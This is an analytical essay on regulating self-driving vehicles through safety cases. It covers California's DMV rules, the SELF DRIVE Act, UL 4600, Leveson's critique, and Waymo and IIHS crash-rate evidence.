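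The evidence must address at least 14 safety areas, by the count in Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026), another law firm's guide to the rules. In its own explanation, the California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* (2026), the department names five core elements:

- functional safety
- safety of the intended function
- artificial intelligence safety
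- cybersecurity
- operational safety

The DMV attributes the list to best practices from an industry group, the Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium, rather than to UL 4600. Aurora's auditors also used the group's guidance. The DMV gives artificial intelligence its own heading because machine learning creates risks that other systems do not have.

The DMV decided against requiring any particular standard because "no single overarching safety standard exists for automated driving systems." A manufacturer must instead state which standards, methods and best practices it used. It can name UL 4600 but gets no automatic credit for doing so.

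Manufacturers persuaded the DMV to soften the requirement between the first draft of April 2025 and the final rules. The DMV removed the word "completed" from the definition because developers keep revising a safety case while the system is in use. It dropped a duty to report material changes to the core elements within ten business days, after commenters complained that "material" was unclear. It also agreed that manufacturers could describe how their evidence supports the safety case without submitting all of it, because it may be highly technical and very long.

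Covington reports that commenters objected to the breadth of the requirement, which they said went further than standard industry definitions such as the one in UL 4600. The DMV rejected the objection. The commenters had a point about the wording, because UL 4600 defines a form of argument without listing the subjects it must cover. The difference is smaller in practice, because a developer that works through UL 4600's prompt elements has to consider far more than five subjects, and UL already treats cybersecurity as part of a complete safety case.

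In another respect, California asks for less than UL 4600, because the DMV starts from a description of the safety case rather than the safety case itself. A weak argument can look convincing in a summary, particularly if the weakness lies in test data that the summary only mentions. The DMV can request more information and consult outside technical experts, who must keep trade secrets confidential. Whether it finds weak arguments therefore depends largely on how often it uses those powers and which experts it hires.

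After the manufacturer gets a permit, it must submit a new description whenever it applies to modify the permit. Seven types of change require a modification, including, according to Covington, changes in the level of automation and the days of operation. The DMV can also ask for the description at other times.

Unlike UL 4600, California also sets a minimum mileage. Before driverless commercial deployment, a car or other light vehicle must have covered at least 100,000 test miles, and a heavy truck at least 1,000,000, of which 200,000 must be in California.

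These distances can expose a system that drives badly, but they are too short to show that serious crashes are rare enough. If crashes are independent, a fleet with a true rate of three serious crashes per 100,000 miles has about a 5% chance (e⁻³) of driving its first 100,000 miles without one. A clean record over that distance therefore rules out, with 95% confidence, only rates above roughly three per 100,000 miles. Human drivers in the United States are involved in a little over one death per 100 million miles. Even a million miles without a serious crash would fall far short of showing that a system is as safe as that, so the safety case needs other evidence.

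California has moved the final decision about acceptable risk from the developer to the DMV. The DMV can grant a deployment permit only if it is satisfied that the vehicle does not pose an "unreasonable risk" of accident, injury or death, but the rules do not define that phrase.

The rules may not last in their present form. Covington reported in May that the California Teamsters, a union that represents truck drivers, had vowed to take legal action, and that leading state and federal policymakers had promised to overturn or negate the rules.

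### Bills in Congress

Representative Bob Latta introduced the *SELF DRIVE Act of 2026* (H.R. 7390) in the U.S. House of Representatives on 5 February 2026. The bill would prohibit manufacturers nationwide from selling an ADS, or a vehicle equipped with one, without first developing a safety case. NHTSA would have until 30 September 2027 to issue a safety standard requiring a safety case for each version of the system. Manufacturers would have to give the safety case to NHTSA on request, but the bill's safety case provisions do not require them to obtain approval or hire an independent assessor before selling the vehicle.

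The bill requires a safety case with the same basic structure as UL 4600, in which arguments and evidence support claims. The safety case must support the manufacturer's conclusion that the design, construction and performance of the ADS will not present an unreasonable risk. It must describe the hardware and software, the operational design domain, and the methods used to analyse hazards. It must also give the manufacturer's performance results and the criteria the manufacturer used to decide whether they were good enough.

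Another list sets out what the system must be able to do. For example, it must recognise the limits of its operational design domain, respond to pedestrians and school buses, obey traffic law and, if it drives without human backup, bring the vehicle to a safe stop. The list also includes a cybersecurity plan. As introduced, the bill cites the wrong paragraph for this list.

The bill's list is narrower than a UL 4600 safety case because it concentrates on the ADS and how it fits into the vehicle. In the earlier example of the muddy lidar, the bill would clearly cover the lidar's capabilities and the software that checks for blockages, but it does not expressly cover whether depot staff clean the sensor.

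The bill also suggests a way around the problem that NHTSA faced in 2020, because it would let the agency set "objective content requirements" for a safety case. An official can check objectively whether a document contains a hazard analysis or acceptance criteria, even if nobody can measure the quality of the argument in the same way. The risk is that companies could comply just by including every required section. NHTSA could still request the safety case and examine its argument critically, for instance during an investigation, but the vehicle might already be on sale by then.

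The bill's safety case provisions don't mention UL 4600. The bill takes its definitions of automated driving from another industry document, the April 2021 edition of J3016, published by the engineering body SAE International. If SAE revises a definition, NHTSA has 120 days to decide whether to adopt the change. Congress could write a similar provision for UL 4600 to avoid repeating AV STEP's reference to an old edition, but it would then have to decide which parts of a very long standard should be binding.

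A federal standard could also stop California from requiring its own safety case, because federal law generally bars a state from keeping a different standard for an aspect of vehicle performance that an FMVSS covers. Whether it would do so depends on the final wording of the bill and of the standard.

The BUILD America 250 Act (H.R. 8870) would create the first federal framework for autonomous commercial vehicles, including trucks, as part of a five-year, $580 billion package. The House Transportation and Infrastructure Committee advanced it by 62 votes to 2 on 22 May 2026, according to the vendor blog Basenor's *Trump Admin Orders NHTSA to Fast-Track National AV Rules* (2026). Any bill that has not become law when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse.

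### The United Nations and Britain

Proposals to require safety cases have advanced further internationally. On 24 June 2026, two days before NHTSA withdrew AV STEP, the United States joined China, Japan and Europe in voting for a UN global technical regulation on automated driving. The vote commits the United States to considering the regulation through its own rulemaking process, but not to adopting it. The draft on which NHTSA had sought comments required a safety management system, monitoring after deployment and the submission of a valid safety case. NHTSA's summary of the draft does not mention UL 4600. In Britain, the Law Commissions' 2022 report, which led to the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, recommended that developers submit a safety case when they apply to have a vehicle authorised as self-driving.

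## Arguments for and against regulating machine-learning systems by safety case

The main argument for safety cases is that nobody can write a full specification for learned driving behaviour. An engineer can specify how quickly a truck must stop and then test it, but nobody can list everything a pedestrian might look like or do. A neural network learns to recognise pedestrians from examples, and testers can only try it on more examples, so someone has to argue that the test examples are enough like what the vehicle will meet on the road. A safety case puts that argument in writing so others can look for weak points.

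The argument also has to stay current. Suppose a developer retrains a network because it missed people in costumes. The new version may detect them better but detect cyclists slightly worse, because retraining changes numbers that the network uses for both. Engineers can often show that a change to one part of a conventional program doesn't affect the rest, but after retraining a network they have to work out how much of the old evidence still applies.

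Supporters of safety cases have included groups that often disagree about driverless cars, such as the Center for Auto Safety (a consumer group), Waymo and the City of New York. When NHTSA proposed AV STEP in 2025, it said that the data, methods and metrics for a binding performance standard did not yet exist, and that aviation, nuclear power and medical devices already used safety cases. These precedents are only partly comparable, because a nuclear engineer can often calculate how a steel vessel will behave at an untested pressure, but no equally reliable theory predicts how a neural network will respond to an unfamiliar scene.

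Koopman, the lead technical contributor to UL 4600, argued in his *Frequently Asked Questions* that the standard would not lock in outdated technology. Under the standard, an assessor judges whether the developer's explanation of safety is credible, and can do so regardless of which sensors or software the vehicle uses.

### Weak safety cases that look complete

Because UL 4600 has no pass mark, a developer can respond to every prompt and still have a weak safety case. Suppose a developer claims that its network misses no more than 1% of pedestrians, tests it on 10,000 images of pedestrians and finds 80 misses. That result is within the limit, but if all the images come from 50 streets in dry weather, it is poor evidence of how the network will perform on a wet night somewhere else. Someone working through a checklist could easily overlook this, because the safety case has a claim, a test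 and a result that meets the claim.

Koopman's point about technology is a good reason not to prescribe sensors, but it doesn't explain why the standard sets no limit on risk. A regulator could require a driverless fleet to cause no more deaths per mile than human drivers do, and leave the technology open. This would stop developers from choosing lenient limits for themselves. But nobody can measure a fleet's death rate before the fleet exists, so the developer would still need a safety case to argue that its vehicles will meet the limit, and an assessor would still have to judge the evidence.

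Under NHTSA's plan for AV STEP, every assessor would have analysed the same nine aspects of the safety case, which NHTSA hoped would reduce the variation between developers. That would have made gaps easier to find, but two assessors could still have disagreed about whether 10,000 images were enough.

### Leveson's critique

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who studies accidents in complex systems, raised a more basic objection in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011). People who try to show that a system is safe tend to notice evidence that it is and explain away evidence that it isn't, which psychologists call confirmation bias. Leveson wanted engineers to look for ways the system could cause harm instead. She also found very little data on whether safety cases prevent accidents.

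She drew on the case of the Nimrod, a British military aircraft. In 2006, one caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people on board died. The aircraft had a safety case, but Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, concluded in 2009 that the people responsible for it had assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for decades. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, had left about 40% of the hazards open.

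Developers of machine-learning systems have many chances to make the same mistake. In Prince's story about the system that could not detect yellow, a developer looking for reassurance would have cited the overall score of above 90%, while one looking for faults would have broken the results down by the colour of people's clothing.

UL 4600 has some protection against this. Its "pitfall" prompts warn developers about known mistakes, and an independent assessor must examine the safety case. But the Nimrod safety case also had an independent adviser, the defence company QinetiQ, which agreed to its sign-off. Independence helps only if the assessor looks hard for faults and does not suffer for finding them. AV STEP's ban on fees that depend on the result would have helped with the second condition. UL 4600 allows the developer's own employees to be assessors, which makes it harder for them to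 report faults.

A more direct remedy is to build the search for counter-evidence into the argument. John Goodenough and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute developed a method for this called eliminative argumentation. For each claim, the developer lists reasons it might be false and tries to eliminate them. The claim that a vehicle detects pedestrians might be false because low sun dazzles the camera, the training data contain few wheelchair users, or some test images also appeared in the training data. If the developer eliminates only two of these doubts, the third stays in the safety case for the assessor to see.

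This works only for doubts that somebody thinks of, and learned systems can fail in ways that nobody expected. Safety performance indicators may reveal such failures, but only once the vehicles are on the road. Leveson's critique is a good reason to require a search for counter-evidence, but a weaker reason to abandon safety cases, because engineers who look for hazards the way she recommends still have to record what they found and why the remaining risk is acceptable. Her complaint about the lack of data is harder to answer, because while developers keep their safety cases private, outside researchers can't check whether companies with better ones have fewer crashes.

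### The legal requirement for objective standards

US law requires Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards to be objective, and carmakers want them to stay objective. Manufacturers certify their own vehicles, and NHTSA checks some of them afterwards. In its comments on AV STEP, the Alliance for Automotive Innovation asked how independent assessment would fit into this system, who would qualify as an assessor, and what body of evidence would be acceptable. It wanted the programme to lead to an objective standard that manufacturers could certify against.

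These are reasonable questions. A manufacturer can certify that a parking brake holds on a slope because anyone can repeat the test, but if it certifies that its own safety case is convincing, it is only restating its opinion. Yet the Alliance also asked NHTSA to let manufacturers self-certify their safety cases, which would remove the outside check without supplying the objective test that makes self-certification meaningful.

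NHTSA's current leadership also favours tests. Jonathan Morrison, who heads the agency, told Bloomberg that he wanted manufacturers to "know with certainty" whether a vehicle complies, and that officials aimed to finish the new requirements before President Trump's term ends. The federal regulatory agenda described the planned tests as "objective, practicable, and repeatable" and scheduled the first formal request for comments for October 2026. The Autonomous Vehicle Industry Association (AVIA) supports a similar rulemaking for driverless trucks, saying it would give companies the certainty they need to invest.

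The best reply is that a repeatable test predicts a learned system's performance less reliably than a brake's. A parking brake that holds on one 20% slope will almost certainly hold on another. A network that detects a test dummy in a car park may not detect a child in a raincoat, and a developer that knows the test in advance can train the network to pass it. NHTSA could randomly vary the dummy, lighting and route, but manufacturers would then be less certain of the result, and it would be harder to show that the test was repeatable.

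The legal objection seems decisive against a federal standard that merely requires a convincing argument, but it is weaker outside federal standards. California already grants permits based on a judgment about unreasonable risk, and NHTSA uses judgment when it considers exemptions. Tests would also be useful for specific skills, such as stopping for a school bus, even if they can't cover every situation a vehicle might encounter.

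### Safety cases that nobody outside sees

Michael Brooks, executive director of the Center for Auto Safety, objected to the secrecy of safety cases when he testified to a House subcommittee about a draft of the SELF DRIVE Act on 13 January 2026. Brooks (2026) compared the safety case to a quiz that manufacturers "write themselves, grade themselves, and never have to turn in". NHTSA would see a safety case only if it demanded one. Producing a safety case would also trigger a broad ban on state and local regulation, and Brooks worried that states would lose much of their power to protect the public in exchange for a document that perhaps nobody outside the company had read.

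Brooks wanted mandatory performance standards, data collection and independent review in addition to the method, which his organisation had asked NHTSA to use in 2021.

The next versions of the bill did not meet his objection. The U.S. House of Representatives discussion draft that he criticised required manufacturers to provide the safety case "upon request". The version introduced in February kept this requirement, as did a replacement text dated 8 February, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 7390* (2026). On 10 February, a House panel advanced the bill by 12 votes to 11. Smart Cities Dive (2026) reported that concerns about overriding state law and about weak data reporting had contributed to the votes against it.

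The replacement text also makes some of the most useful parts of a safety case optional. The manufacturer would need a safety case for each version of the driving system, but could leave out safety performance indicators, the procedure for assessing software updates and plans for learning from incidents. This is a serious omission for a learned system, because NHTSA could receive a good argument for why the developer expected the vehicle to be safe but no explanation of how the developer would find out if it was wrong.

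Even a private safety case can be useful, because writing one can lead engineers to find problems they would otherwise miss. A company also knows that NHTSA may demand the document after a crash, which gives it a reason to be honest. But that scrutiny may come only after someone has been hurt, and it won't deter a company that believes its own weak argument. Complete secrecy also isn't needed to protect trade secrets, since California's DMV can consult outside experts who must keep them confidential. Brooks's objection is therefore valid against the draft bill, but a law could meet it by requiring companies to submit their safety cases before deployment.

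### Whether regulators can judge a safety case

Even if a regulator receives every safety case, it may not have the staff to understand them. To address this, NHTSA would have had a specialist under AV STEP read the safety case first and point out the parts that mattered. The specialist's findings would have been "informative but not determinative", leaving the decision to NHTSA.

The Alliance for Automotive Innovation doubted that independent assessors could do the job, and questioned whether NHTSA could make effective use of some of the data it wanted. But it argued that NHTSA's own review should be fairly simple because the assessors would already have done most of the technical work. It also wanted applications to be approved automatically if NHTSA did not decide within 180 days. If the Alliance's doubts about the assessors were justified, a weak safety case could then be approved without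 any competent person having examined it.

A regulator can check a safety case without repeating all of the developer's work, by choosing a few important claims and tracing each one back to the raw data. It can also ask which tests the vehicle failed and what the developer did about them. Both checks require people who understand machine learning, but perhaps not many.

Tests require expertise as well. An agency that can't tell whether a developer's evidence on pedestrian detection is good would also struggle to design a good test of it. The lack of skilled staff is a problem, but it is mostly a reason to hire them, and it doesn't favour tests over safety cases.

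### Crash records as an alternative

Another approach is to rely less on a developer's arguments and more on how often its vehicles crash. Waymo now has substantial evidence of this kind. In November 2026, Fortune reported on the company's analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles through June. Waymo found that its cars were involved in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers would have been over the same distance.

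Waymo did that analysis itself, so a study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group funded by insurers, is a useful check. *Waymo's Driverless Cars Crash Less than Humans* (Walford, 2026) reports that the IIHS found Waymo's driverless cars had 68% fewer crashes per mile than human drivers in San Francisco, Phoenix, Los Angeles and Austin. The two figures are compatible because Waymo counted injury crashes, while the IIHS counted crashes that a person would typically report to the police.

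The IIHS researchers started with crash reports that Waymo, Cruise, Zoox and others had submitted to NHTSA from 2021 to 2024. They removed hundreds of duplicates, along with incidents that happened off public roads, without the automation engaged or without a real crash. About half of human drivers' crashes go unreported, but self-driving companies had to report even trivial incidents, such as a car scraping its underside while entering a car park. To make the two comparable, the researchers counted only crashes for which they judged that a reasonable person would have called the police. They counted a crash if an airbag deployed, for example, but not if someone complained of pain and then left the scene.

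Those judgments affect the result, but probably not enough to reverse it. A 68% reduction means 32 crashes for every 100 that human drivers would have had. Even if the researchers had wrongly discarded a third of the Waymo crashes that should have counted, the true number would be 48, still a 52% reduction.

For common crashes in the cities where Waymo operates, this is better evidence than any safety case could provide. It is much weaker evidence about deaths. If Waymo's cars had been involved in no deaths in 270 million miles, that would rule out only rates above about 1.1 per 100 million miles (3 ÷ 270 million) with 95% confidence, and the rate for human drivers in the United States is also a little over one. A single death would raise the limit to about 1.8. A large fall in injury crashes makes a fall in deaths likely, but driverless cars can fail in ways that human drivers rarely do,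 as when the robotaxi described earlier dragged a pedestrian underneath it.

Crash records also combine the results of many software versions. A fleet that drives 5 million miles a week needs about a year to cover 270 million miles, and the developer may update the software many times in that year. The newest version has no record of its own, so the developer has to argue that the older results still apply to it. The developer has to make a similar argument when it expands to a city with snow, or from city streets to motorways.

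A good average can also hide a specific failure. Bloomberg reported in July that Waymo had recalled thousands of vehicles and suspended motorway driving after its cars drove through construction zones at speed. In November, according to Fortune, California barred the company's driverless cars from motorways after several entered a construction closure. Its cars had also repeatedly failed to slow or stop for school buses. A car that passes a stopped school bus doesn't appear in the crash statistics unless it hits something. These failures also count against safety cases, because Waymo had one that an outside company had audited.

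Outsiders cannot calculate a crash rate for most other companies, because federal rules require companies to report crashes but not the miles they drive, and only Waymo voluntarily publishes its driverless mileage. The IIHS's president, David Harkey, concluded that the present system was not good enough for continuous monitoring of a large expansion. The replacement text of the SELF DRIVE Act would help by requiring every manufacturer to report its mileage each quarter.

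Better crash reporting would not help much with driverless trucks yet, because some operators, such as Gatik, have driven so few miles. A regulator would have to let the trucks drive millions of miles before it had a meaningful crash record. The BUILD America 250 Act would instead require manufacturers to demonstrate their trucks' abilities through a safety case, according to Overdrive's *Parking, predatory truck leasing, ELD certification*.
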